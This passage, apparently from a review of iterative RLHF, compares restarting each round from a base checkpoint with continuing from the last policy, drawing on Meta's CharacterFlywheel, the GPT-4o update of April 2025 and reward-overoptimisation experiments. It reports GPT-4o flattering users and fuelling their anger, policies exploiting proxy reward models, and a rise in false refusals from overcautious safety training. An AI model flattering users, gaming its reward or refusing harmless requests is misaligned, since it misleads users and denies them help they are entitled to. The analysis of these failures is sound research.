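| Model-written answers | From the previous version only, then from all versions after V3 | From the best recent models, plus synthetic examples |
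| Policy weights | Apparently none between versions | None between rounds |

Unlike Anthropic's weekly policies, Meta's models were trained to imitate earlier models' answers, so they could pick up those models' habits directly. In early rounds, the Llama 3 team found that the training data had too many emojis and exclamation marks and an overly apologetic tone. Restarting from the pretrained model couldn't fix this, because the next model would have learned the same habits from the same answers. The team wrote rules to remove or alter the offending examples and limited the share that contained phrases such as "I'm sorry". When behaviour is passed on through data, people can find and delete a bad habit much more easily than they could in a model's weights.

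The two smaller Llama 3 models became much better at coding after training on a larger model's output, but training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own output didn't help and sometimes made it worse. Meta therefore added feedback from outside the model. Llama 3 wrote programs, software checked them for errors and ran tests, and the model then tried to fix the failures. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision. Meta kept only the dialogues that passed every check, roughly a million in total.

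For Llama 3, Meta also trained a separate coding expert by branching off the main pretraining run and continuing on a trillion tokens, mostly of code. The expert helped collect annotations and wrote answers to coding prompts, so the main assistant could learn from it through training data.

Neither of Meta's accounts isolates the effect of the starting checkpoint. Isolating it would require training two models on the same data, one starting from the pretrained checkpoint and the other from the previous round's policy. Meta also changed the amount of data, the prompts and the reward model from round to round, so we can't tell from the improvement across versions whether restarting helped.

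### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

*CharacterFlywheel*, Meta's later account from March 2026, is about a chat product. Some other developers have run preference training without collecting new human comparisons.

*Llama-Nemotron* (May 2025) describes how NVIDIA trained a 49-billion-parameter model for two iterations of 500 steps against the same reward model. The model's score on Arena Hard, an automated test of chat ability, rose from 69.1 to 88.1. The other benchmarks also improved, except one for following instructions. People supplied no new judgements between the iterations, so the gain came from further training on the model's own new answers. In describing this stage, NVIDIA doesn't say whether the second iteration started from the first one's weights.

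The benefit of further iterations seems to depend on how strong the reward model is. NVIDIA used a method that *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* had tested in February 2025. There, a 70-billion-parameter model kept improving over successive iterations when a strong 340-billion-parameter reward model judged its answers. But with a reward model trained only on the preference dataset, online training barely improved on the SFT model.

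Two recipes from 2026 also rely on a late RLHF stage. *Nemotron 3 Super* (April) goes through its training stages once, with RLHF after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results and on software engineering. *Rufus-Air* (September) uses an existing open reward model. It takes its prompts from Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness dataset but does not train the policy on the human preferences recorded there.

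Other developers continued to use improved models to improve the training data for later rounds. *Every FLOP Counts* (March 2025), a report on the Ling models, describes cycles of supervised training and DPO in which the best earlier model refines the data for the next cycle. Two reports on models that handle images as well as text do this with "cold-start" data, the examples that prepare a model for reinforcement learning. One of them, *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (July 2025), describes adding good answers from reinforcement-learning checkpoints to this data before later rounds.

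*Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025), from September, gives a fuller procedure. After reinforcement learning, the improved model answers the cold-start prompts again. Where the reward model scores a new answer above the old one, the new answer replaces it. The developers then train a new cold-start model on the updated data, and the next round of reinforcement learning starts there. The resulting policy reaches the next round through its answers, much as in Meta's rejection sampling. (DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, is a better-known case of going back to a base model with improved data.)

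Losing abilities between stages has also remained a concern. *GLM-5* (February 2026) ends its staged training with distillation across the stages to recover abilities that later training had weakened. Meta had addressed a similar problem in Llama 2 by bringing back answers from earlier rounds.

*Llama-Nemotron* reports that NVIDIA began reinforcement learning for its largest model from an earlier supervised checkpoint, even though others had higher benchmark scores, because longer supervised training made later gains less likely. NVIDIA made this choice within one training sequence, not between rounds, but it suggests that starting a round from a heavily trained model could limit the gains from that round.

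*Qwen-CUA* (2026), published in August by Alibaba's Qwen team and its collaborators, makes the most explicit argument for restarting. It describes an agent that operates computers through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, trained over several iterations. Supervised training always starts from the same checkpoint, taken partway between pretraining and assistant training. The team uses each finished agent to identify tasks that are still too hard, collects new demonstrations from stronger teacher models and people, and trains a fresh agent on the updated mixture. The stated aim is to pass on improvements through selected data and avoid "inherited optimization drift", the unwanted changes that build up when one model is trained repeatedly. The rewards came from programs that checked whether a task was complete, not from human preferences. The team also changed its teachers, data and tasks between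 iterations and ran no matching series that continued from the previous agent, so the paper does not test its argument for restarting.

*ABot-ER* (2026), an October report on a model for reasoning about physical scenes, describes using both approaches over six rounds. When the developers changed the coordinate system, the rules for admitting data or how they taught planning, they retrained from the pretrained model, because knowledge of the old conventions would interfere with the new ones. When they only adjusted the proportions of the data, they continued from an earlier checkpoint. For the released model, they went back to the pretrained weights and trained in two stages, using data derived from the fourth round. They also compared one pass of training with a chain of six, but the chain had received five times as much training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of chaining from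 that of the extra training.

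## Models updated from live user traffic: Meta's social chat and GPT-4o

The developers described so far mostly paid people to compare answers. A company with a popular chatbot can also learn from its users, who supply realistic prompts, click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and keep using the chatbot or stop. Meta and OpenAI have both described training successive versions of a product this way. Both seem to have started each new version from an early checkpoint, but some faults still passed from one version to the next.

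### One cycle of Meta's character chat

In July 2024, Meta launched AI Studio, which let people create chatbot characters with a chosen name, personality and tone and share them on Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp (Meta, 2024). *CharacterFlywheel* describes 15 versions of the language model behind these characters, dated from March 2024 to March 2025. The first seven preceded the public launch, and the other eight went to users. Since August 2026, people can no longer create new characters, but existing ones continue on newer models.

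A cycle begins when a new version goes live. Meta logs its conversations, removes those that fail privacy and safety filters, and discards near-duplicates. It then adjusts the sample so that at least 10% is opening exchanges and no character supplies more than 3%. Annotators read the character's description and the conversation so far, and pick the more engaging of two replies. In some sessions they chat with the character themselves and judge each turn. Meta filters out pairs whose replies differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model doesn't simply learn to prefer long replies.

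Meta trains two reward models on the comparisons. One scores a single reply and supplies the reward for reinforcement learning, while the other takes both replies as input and serves as a check during evaluation. Meta then rebuilds its rejection-sampling set from the latest traffic, adding the best reply to a prompt only if its score passes a threshold. Some of the replies come from 405-billion-parameter models, which Meta trains in parallel but doesn't deploy. It deploys only 70-billion-parameter versions, so the deployed model learns partly by distillation from a larger one.

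Policy training has three stages. The first is supervised training on the selected replies, safety examples, corrections for known failures, and the data Meta had used to turn Llama 3.1 into an assistant. A small DPO step then fixes urgent safety and style problems. The last stage is reinforcement learning on conversations from user traffic. The reference model is a running average of the initial and intermediate checkpoints, so it changes during training.

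Meta prefers conversations where the scores of different replies vary widely. It found that choosing conversations with the lowest average score over-represented role-play and romantic chats fourfold, because these chats tend to be long and long conversations get lower scores whatever the reply.

### Which Llama the versions started from

Supervised training starts from "the Llama 3.1 70B checkpoint", but *CharacterFlywheel* doesn't specify whether this is the base model or the instruct model, which Meta had already trained as an assistant. The training mixture includes Llama 3.1's assistant data, which suggests the base model, since the instruct model would already have learned from that data. But Meta could have repeated it to prevent forgetting. The benchmark table suggests the instruct model, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama listed as the baseline scores 87.5% on an instruction-following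 test, far higher than one would expect of a base model. But Meta may have used the instruct model only as a natural comparison. Starting from the base model would match what Meta did in each round of Llama 3, but the evidence doesn't settle the question.

The earliest versions probably started from a model older than Llama 3.1. V1 is dated 11 March 2024, and Meta released Llama 3.1 in late July, according to the news site Verdict. Meta could have used unreleased checkpoints, but the benchmark scores suggest an older model. Between V2 in late March and V3 in late April, the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 72.3% to 80.3%, and the score on a set of graduate-level science questions rose from 26.5% to 41.3%. Training a model to play characters is unlikely to improve its science scores that much. Meta released the first Llama 3 models in April 2024, so V3 may well have been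 the first version built on one of them. The MMLU score rose again, from 79.5% to 83.2%, between V7 and V8, the first version after the release of Llama 3.1.

If Meta did change the underlying model, it had to restart, because a developer can't carry the previous policy's weights into a different pretrained model. It could still reuse the prompts, comparisons and selected replies. Meta appears to have restarted even when the underlying model stayed the same, since the paper describes training "a new chat model" through all three stages in each cycle.

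### What the A/B tests found

Before launch, annotators compared each version with the one before. For V2 through V7, they preferred the new version 50.2% to 52.5% of the time, while the reward model had scored it higher 53.6% to 57.6% of the time. The reward model got the direction right but overestimated the gains, as Anthropic's had.

After launch, Meta typically tested a new model by giving it a random 10% of traffic, giving the current model another random 10%, and comparing the two groups over seven days. Engagement breadth is the average share of periods in the week when a user engaged at all. Engagement depth is the average total engagement among users who engaged at least once. Each win rate in the table is the share of prompts on which a reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's.

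| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Win rate on user traffic | Win rate on internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.38% | +3.52% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.73% | +1.38% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.09% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.47% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.12% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
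| V15 | +0.41% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Meta's researchers count seven of the eight versions as improvements. This slightly overstates V8's result, since its breadth fell a little, though by less than the margin of error. Only V10, V11, V13 and V14 have gains on both measures that are clearly distinguishable from zero.

Some of these gains had little to do with preference training. V9 introduced pictures on request, and in a test against text-only chat this feature raised breadth by 1.7%, about as much as V9 gained in total. V10 could add pictures without being asked, and the researchers call this the main cause of its higher engagement. Because Meta assigned users at random, the tests are good evidence that a new version changed how much people used the product that week, but much weaker evidence about which part of the training was responsible. A week is also too short to tell whether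 a novelty wears off.

### The version that scored too well

V12 had the highest win rate on user traffic of any version, and it was the only one that clearly reduced engagement on either measure. On internal traffic, which came from contractors and Meta's own specialists, the reward model scored the older version's replies higher. The researchers attributed this to overoptimisation. They set a 65% ceiling on win rates, with 60% as the ideal, and now treat a large gap between the user and internal win rates as a warning sign.

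The ceiling is a reasonable precaution, but one failure in eight versions is too little evidence to set an exact limit. V11 had reached 66.5% on user traffic and was very successful. The researchers report that V13 to V15 stayed within the limit, but by their own figures V14 reached 68.1%, and it had the largest gain in breadth of any version. The gap between the two win rates separates V12 from the other versions much more clearly, since it was 27 points for V12 and at most 11 for the others.

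V13 recovered strongly, with a 19.4% gain in depth, but if it was tested against V12, part of that gain may only reverse V12's loss. Either restarting or continuing from V11 would have kept V12's mistakes out of V13's weights.

### How quickly the data aged

Meta tested its reward models on later batches of comparisons, collected roughly a month apart. The models picked the preferred reply about 55–60% of the time on logged conversations and 50–55% of the time on conversations that annotators held themselves. Guessing would give 50%. Once a batch was in the training data, accuracy on it rose to at least 72% for logged conversations and 63% for the annotators' own.

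Noise in the labels explains some of the low accuracy. When three annotators judged each pair, training a reward model raised its accuracy by about four points on the pairs where all three agreed, but hardly at all when it was tested against the choice of one annotator picked at random. But noise can't explain why accuracy improved so much after training on a batch. Each batch contained something new that the reward model could learn, perhaps because the models, the users' requests or the annotators' habits had changed. A reward model trained on last month's comparisons may therefore score the next version's replies inaccurately, whichever checkpoint that version starts from.

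Older prompts were also less effective. *CharacterFlywheel* reports an experiment in which two policies began reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint, one with prompts from the latest model's traffic and the other with prompts from earlier versions' traffic. In an A/B test, the policy trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth, while changing the reinforcement learning algorithm, in a separate comparison, raised breadth by 1.52%. The prompt experiment is the cleanest comparison in the paper because both policies started from the same checkpoint.

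Recent prompts may cover different topics from old ones. Each prompt is also an unfinished conversation in which an earlier model wrote the character's replies, and in recent prompts that model is much like the one being trained.

### How habits passed through the conversations

A new model can also pick up habits from the earlier replies in its prompts. Meta's researchers tried to stop a policy from using more and more emojis by removing them all from its replies before the reward model scored them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers concluded that the policy was copying the style of earlier turns, and they now clean up the prompts as well as the training replies.

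In Llama 2 and Llama 3, habits passed from one round to the next through the answers chosen for supervised training. Habits can also pass through live traffic. If one version overuses emojis, its logs will contain many of them, and the next version, which is trained on those logs, can pick up the habit even if it starts from a checkpoint that never had it.

False refusals, in which a model declines a harmless request, also took several versions to fix. On internal traffic they rose from 17.0% of replies in V4 to 29.0% in V5, which the researchers attribute to overcautious safety training. The rate then fell gradually to 23.6%, 22.0%, 21.5% and 19.8%, and returned to V4's level only with V10. If each of these versions started afresh, the data or the reward must have reintroduced the caution each time. Meta corrected the fault by measuring false refusals and changing the training in response,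 although the researchers present such recoveries as evidence that the process corrects itself.

### Engagement as the goal

Every part of this process aims at engagement. Annotators choose the more engaging reply, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the A/B tests measure how much people use the product. Meta also tracked refusals, preachiness, formatting and how well characters followed their instructions, and it screened for safety. None of the response measures it lists would detect flattery or agreement with a false claim. One is the share of replies with positive sentiment, which rose from 47.3% in V1 to 63.0% in V8, and Meta treats this rise as an improvement.

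Meta considered training directly on users' reactions. It built models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes, and their scores largely agreed with those of the main reward model. But the researchers found several reasons not to use these predictions as rewards in reinforcement learning. Users often skipped the thumbs-up after a useful clarifying question and gave it only after the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs-ups would favour long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes, which teaches the model to reward flattery. Thumbs-up rates also varied by type of conversation, so a model could predict them from the topic, regardless of the reply's quality. Meta therefore used the predictions only to help rank replies for rejection sampling, where their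 flaws can do less harm.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had given users' ratings a more direct role. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the updated model was markedly sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as a tendency to affirm a user's stance even when it conflicts with the facts or sound judgement. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

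By then OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new post-training. To post-train a model, OpenAI takes a pretrained base model, fine-tunes it on ideal responses written by people or existing models, and applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once. Teams test many small changes separately and then combine them in a single model. This description suggests that each update started again from a base model, not from the previous update. But it is general, and OpenAI doesn't specify which base model it used for the April update or whether all five updates shared one.

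The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI published no experiment that separates the effects of the changes. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also described thumbs ratings as part of how OpenAI normally teaches its models, so ratings may have had some influence before April.

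A small shift in the weights given to different rewards can reverse what a policy does. Suppose a user states something false, and the reference model is equally likely to correct the user or agree. The main reward scores the correction 1 point higher, and a reward based on ratings scores agreement 1.5 points higher. If the main reward has 70% of the weight, the correction leads by 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.25 points. With equal weights, agreement leads by 0.25 points. At a β of 0.1, this shift reduces how often the ideal policy corrects the user from 92% to 8%, whether or not training restarts.

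Good evidence indicates that ratings favour agreement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or other harms. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. But participants also rated the sycophantic responses as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again, according to a preprint of the study (Cheng, 2025). Training on ratings or return visits would therefore reward this harmful behaviour.

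The same bias can enter through ordinary preference comparisons, without thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. If people tend to prefer answers that accept their premises, a reward model can learn to reward agreement, and policy training then amplifies that bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* measures how much reward models favour agreement, across several models and datasets, and finds that this bias predicts the direction in which a policy's behaviour changes.

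### Why the tests missed it

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how OpenAI chose the update. Engineers made many candidates with slightly different recipes, and OpenAI tested the handful that did best on intelligence and safety tests with a sample of users. Users preferred the responses of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was too eager to validate people and to prolong conversations, but OpenAI released it anyway.

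OpenAI acknowledges that it gave the positive results from users more weight than its expert testers' doubts, and that its pre-release checks included no test for sycophancy. The A/B test couldn't substitute for one, because people who like flattery will also prefer a flattering model in a trial.

Meta caught V12 in testing because it failed to increase engagement, which was Meta's goal. HH, by contrast, did well on the measures OpenAI was watching. A version of Meta's character model that won users over by flattering them would also pass Meta's A/B tests, because it would increase engagement. The steady gains in *CharacterFlywheel* are therefore not evidence that users were better off.

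### The version OpenAI went back to

In April, OpenAI rolled GPT-4o back to an older set of weights. A rollback removes what the latest update added but keeps any faults the older version had. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version, known as GG and dating from late March, was also too sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly said the same of "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

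If OpenAI did start each update from a base model, GG and HH came from separate training runs and both became sycophantic, most likely because they shared much of their data and many of their rewards. The ratings reward that OpenAI added in April can't explain GG's sycophancy, although earlier use of ratings might. Both updates could also have learned sycophancy from example responses written by existing models. None of these explanations requires one update to have started from the other's weights, and OpenAI hasn't published enough to decide between them.

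### What changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat personality and behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to test for sycophancy before each release. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, August 2025) added that the company had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. It didn't explain how the company now weighted feedback.

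OpenAI gave more detail about GPT-5, released that month. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, where lower is better, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The drop is large, but GPT-5 was a new model, so the new reward may not account for all of it. GPT-5 was also trained to lower a sycophancy score, so it may do better on similar tests than it does with users.

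OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, but user feedback still shapes its models. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a March 2026 update to tone and conversational flow directly reflected such feedback. At GPT-5's launch, the router that chose a model for each request also trained continuously on user signals, including how often people preferred a response and when they switched models. OpenAI still counts daily, weekly and monthly return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, and HH had done well on the daily measure.

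## Experiments that vary the starting point of each round

The companies' results don't show what the starting checkpoint contributed, because too much else changed between versions. A simulation can hold the other factors constant. Researchers can replace the human judges with a program, run the same rounds many times while changing one setting, and score the finished policies with the same program.

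### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out how to do this for a single round. A large "gold" reward model labels pairs of answers, as people would. The researchers train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on those labels, and then train a policy against the proxy. Since the gold model can score any number of answers, they can follow both scores as the policy moves away from the model it started from. The proxy's score keeps climbing. The gold score climbs, peaks and then falls. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the change in gold score with the formula

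d · (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and is back where it began at d = e^(α/β). In terms of KL, a policy loses everything it gained by the time it has gone about 7.4 times as far as the peak.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also predicts what repeated rounds would do. Suppose each of k rounds collects fresh comparisons, starts where the last one stopped and covers a distance of d/k. If the distances add up and α and β stay the same, the total gain is

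d · (α − β log d + β log k)

This is β · d · log k more than a single run gains over the same distance. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so going from two rounds to four helps only as much as going from one to two.

The extra rounds change only the β part. Gao and colleagues link this to two versions of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops working well once people optimise for it. In the "extremal" version, the policy has changed so much that the proxy and the gold model no longer agree on its answers, and fresh comparisons help. In the "regressional" version, the score is noisy, so the top-scoring answers are partly lucky, and according to the formula more rounds won't help.

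This prediction is about continuation with short rounds, and it came from the formula, not from running any rounds. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, also ran only a single round, but their set-up was small enough to repeat easily. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi adopted much of it for the most direct test so far of where each round should start.

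### Four rounds and three settings

Wolf and colleagues used a policy with 410 million parameters, first fine-tuned on example answers from AlpacaFarm, a public set of instructions for experiments of this kind. In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters, itself trained on human preferences, picked one. A proxy reward model with 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs, trained on these choices. The policy then trained against the proxy for 6,000 steps of PPO. The researchers ran four rounds, usually with eight random seeds, and scored the policy every 300 steps on 2,000 instructions it had not trained on.

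They varied three things:

| Setting | Options |
|---|---|
| Comparisons for the reward model | The latest batch; all batches joined; an equal sample from every batch, with the total held at one batch's size |
| Reward used for the policy | The latest reward model; the mean or the minimum of all the reward models' scores; one model with the average of their weights |
| Starting checkpoint | The SFT model; the last policy; an interpolation between the last policy and the checkpoint it had started from |

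By the fourth round, joining gives the reward model 4,000 comparisons to train on, while sampling gives it 250 from each of the four batches.

The interpolation rule works directly on the weights:

start of round k = (1 − η) · (start of round k − 1) + η · (policy at the end of round k − 1)

Each round of training moves the model's weights away from a starting point. The next round starts from that old starting point plus a fraction η of the movement. The next round is therefore a restart from the same point if η is 0, and a continuation from the newly trained weights if η is 1.

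### What the extra rounds did for the reward model

When Wolf and colleagues combined all the comparisons and restarted every round from the SFT model, the gap between the proxy score and the gold score narrowed in each round. The gold score at a given KL also rose, though most methods gained little after the third round. This roughly matches a log k term, although the formula describes training that continues from the previous round's model. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every setting.

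Two reward models may agree on average but disagree about the highest-scoring answers, which policy training makes more common. The researchers therefore also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, after rescaling each to the same mean and spread. The distributions became more similar while the policy was approaching the kind of answers in the newest comparisons. Past that point they diverged again in every round, and fastest in the first.

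The tests of the three data rules differ only in the choice of comparisons, because in all of them the policy restarts from the SFT model and trains against the latest reward model. Combining all the batches worked best, particularly at KL values between 50 and 200. Sampling came second, slightly ahead of using the latest batch alone. All three were far better than a single round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL passed about 200, while the fourth-round policies still had positive scores at high KL.

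Anthropic's controlled test only partly answered whether comparisons of a trained policy's answers are more useful than the same number of comparisons of an early model's answers. One of these results helps answer that question. Under the latest-batch rule, the reward model trains on 1,000 comparisons in both round 1 and round 4, and the policy starts from the same checkpoint. Only the source of the answers differs, and the collapse at high KL is gone in round 4. The experiment involves neither rejection sampling nor a changing pool of crowdworkers, both of which complicated Anthropic's result. The evidence is a bit weaker than for the other settings because Wolf and colleagues had only enough computing time to run this one with four seeds.

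The advantage of joining is harder to interpret. By round 4 the joined set is four times as large, and Wolf and colleagues attribute the advantage to size because Gao and colleagues had found that larger datasets reduce overoptimisation. But Wolf and colleagues did not test 4,000 comparisons of a single policy's answers, so some of the advantage could come from having answers from several policies.

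Combining reward models helped less than joining the data. With the small proxies, averaging the scores or the weights of all the reward models so far did about as well as using only the latest one. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) had reported good results from averaging reward models' weights, but Wolf and colleagues averaged models trained on quite different answers, which may be why they saw little benefit. With the 160-million-parameter proxies, taking the mean or minimum score worked much better and came close to joining the data by the fourth round.

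### Restarting, continuing and interpolating

None of the other starting points beat a restart from the SFT model with joined data. Restarting with sampled data was about as robust.

Continuation did worst. The policy overoptimised in the first two rounds, and its mean gold score didn't get above zero in the third or fourth, even though each round used a new reward model trained partly on the policy's latest answers.

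Interpolation came in between. Its average performance improved steadily from round to round but was still below that of restarting in the fourth, and it did not recover individual seeds that had overoptimised badly. It did substantially better with the larger proxy. Wolf and colleagues suggest that a better reward model gives the policy more useful corrections and does less damage, so the weights being blended are better. They think interpolation might match or overtake restarting after more rounds. This is plausible, because a restarted policy has to make all its progress in one round's training, but four rounds are too few to test it.

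### Why the continued policy didn't recover

Part of the explanation is that a continued policy starts each round where the last one ended, so its KL divergence from the SFT model builds up. By the end of round 4, it has trained for 24,000 steps, compared with 6,000 for a restarted policy.

Wolf and colleagues also point to falling entropy, which means the policy's answers become less varied. Reinforcement learning can only make an answer more likely if the policy sometimes produces it. When a policy gives almost the same answer every time, its samples get almost the same score, which leaves little signal for training and makes comparisons between them less informative.

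There may be a third reason, which Wolf and colleagues don't test. Suppose that by the end of round 1 the policy adds a pointless closing question to every answer. In round 2, both answers in every new pair have the question, so the picks contain no information about whether it is good or bad. A reward model trained on those picks will score answers about the same with or without it, so further training won't teach the continued policy to drop the question. A restarted policy avoids this problem because the SFT model doesn't add closing questions and the reward won't teach it to. An older batch, in which some answers had the question and others didn't, would help in both cases, but only the continued policy needs it.

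The failure is compatible with Gao and colleagues' prediction that continuing with fresh comparisons should help, because their formula divides a fixed distance among the rounds, whereas every round in this experiment was full length. If one round goes so far that it lowers the gold score, the same formula implies that each additional round of that length will lower it further.

### What the comparison holds fixed

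The headline comparison is between the best restart, which uses joined data, and a continuation that uses sampled data, so the two differ in both starting point and data. The fair comparison is with the restart that also used sampled data, which improved in every round while the continuation stalled. The difference in data therefore can't explain the continuation's failure.

The reference model changes along with the starting checkpoint for interpolated policies, and presumably for continued ones, but this probably isn't another problem, because the KL penalty is even weaker here than it was at Anthropic. With β at 0.0001, a KL of 200 lowers the score by only 0.02 points. Gao and colleagues also found, in their own setting, that a KL penalty didn't change a policy's gold score at a given KL.

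Training length is a more serious difference. Every policy trains for 6,000 steps per round, long enough for a first-round policy to go well past the peak of its gold score, and the next round then builds on the result. A developer who meant to continue from a policy would normally stop earlier. Anthropic's runs typically stayed below a KL of 100, and the damage in this simulation appears above 200. A version with 1,500 steps per round, or one that started each round from the previous round's best checkpoint instead of its last, would be a much better test of continuation in practice. Wolf and colleagues say that early stopping matters for any start other than the SFT model.

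Comparing the policies at equal KL corrects for some of this, but not reliably. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns that KL is a poor measure of how much a policy has been optimised when the methods differ. A restarted policy could reach a KL of 150 very differently from one trained against three reward models in succession.

The fixed length also means the experiment can't show whether continuing takes less compute, which is its main potential advantage. Each round uses the same compute under every rule, even if a continuation needs only a quarter of the steps. A full set of four rounds took about 35 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip for each seed, plus 18 hours of scoring by the gold model.

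Sampling the data probably puts continuation at a disadvantage as well. In round 4, only 250 of the 1,000 comparisons are between answers from the policy that training starts from. The older comparisons are useful to a restarted policy, which again produces answers like those in the older batches as it trains, but less so to a continued policy, which no longer produces such answers. Wolf and colleagues don't report continuation with joined data, which would have been the natural counterpart to the best restart. They also don't state the value of η for interpolation or which comparisons the reward model used, so interpolation's ranking against the other methods is less certain.

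The experiment is also small. Its 70-million-parameter reward model was trained on 1,000 comparisons, which makes it easy to exploit, whereas Meta had more than a million comparisons for Llama 2. Wolf and colleagues justify their small policy by citing Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size didn't affect the shape of the curve. The size of the reward model does matter, however, since more than doubling it narrowed the differences between methods. The judge, called the gold model, is also simulated. Its standards stay fixed, unlike those of a pool of crowdworkers, which makes the results easier to interpret, but at high KL the policies may have been producing answers that the gold model misjudged.

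The experiment supports the conclusion that throwing away the weights and keeping the comparisons is much safer than continuing from those weights if each round runs long enough to overoptimise a weak reward model. It provides little evidence about a developer with a good reward model who stops each round early.

### WARP and the origin of interpolation

Wolf and colleagues took their interpolation rule from *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024), a method that Google DeepMind had published a year earlier for a different problem. *WARP* used one fixed reward model and no new comparisons. The goal was the highest possible reward for a given KL from the SFT model, because the team treated KL as a measure of how much the policy had forgotten from pretraining. With a fixed reward model, restarting would repeat the first round, so only the weights could carry progress from one round to the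 next.

WARP, short for weight averaged rewarded policies, averages weights at three points in each round. The first is during training, where the reference model is a running average of the policy's own weights. At every step the average moves 1% of the way towards the current policy, so it trails by about 100 steps. The penalty therefore limits sudden changes without permanently tying the policy to the SFT model. As the earlier derivation showed, a moving reference lets the effects of training add up. In runs with the reference fixed at the SFT model, the reward levelled off at about −0.62 with β at 0.1 and −0.46 with β at 0.01. With no penalty, the reward rose quickly, but the KL reached 200 within about 1,000 steps. The moving reference gave a higher reward at most levels of KL.

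Next, WARP merges two policies that trained separately from the same starting checkpoint. The runs differ only in the order of their prompts, yet they move through weight space in almost perpendicular directions. Averaging them in the ordinary way therefore loses distance. If each policy has moved a distance l from the start, the plain average of two perpendicular movements is only √½ · l, or 71% as long. WARP uses spherical interpolation, which corrects for this. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the two movements and Ω is the angle between them, an equal merge is

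start + (sin(Ω/2) / sin Ω) · (δ₁ + δ₂)

At 90 degrees the factor is about 0.71, and the merged movement has length l again. The merged policy scored higher than either of its two source policies, at a slightly higher KL. A plain average mostly lowered the KL instead.

In the last step, WARP interpolates from the merged policy back towards the round's starting checkpoint, usually keeping 30% of the movement, and begins the next round there. This gives up some reward but reduces the KL by proportionally more. Ramé and colleagues' explanation assumes that small changes in the weights have roughly linear effects. A policy halfway back should then have no more than half the KL, and in their measurements it kept more than half of the reward gain.

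WARP interpolates each round's result back towards that round's own starting point, so the starting checkpoints still move steadily away from the SFT model. If every round moved the weights by the same amount in the same direction, then after five rounds at η = 0.3 the next start would be 1.5 such movements from the SFT model. Interpolating towards the SFT model each time would instead cap the distance at 0.43 of a movement, and the first round's contribution would shrink to 9% of its movement after the second round and 3% after the third. Under WARP's rule, later interpolation never dilutes what the first round taught, including any faults. Ramé and colleagues compared the two methods and found similar trade-offs between reward and KL. They chose the round's own start because it lets them keep η constant and still progress to higher KL.

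They also tried starting the second round with η at 0.5, which did better than 0.3 at high KL but worse below a KL of about 65. They compare η to a learning rate, since small steps give better results if there is enough computing power for many rounds.

### What WARP's five rounds achieved

The experiments used Gemma 7B, one of Google's open models, and ran for five rounds. The reward at a given KL rose in every round, but by less each time. Ramé and colleagues also compared the policies' answers with those of models from the company Mistral. An answer scored 0.5 if it was slightly better than its rival, 1 if it was better and 1.5 if it was much better, and worse answers got negative scores.

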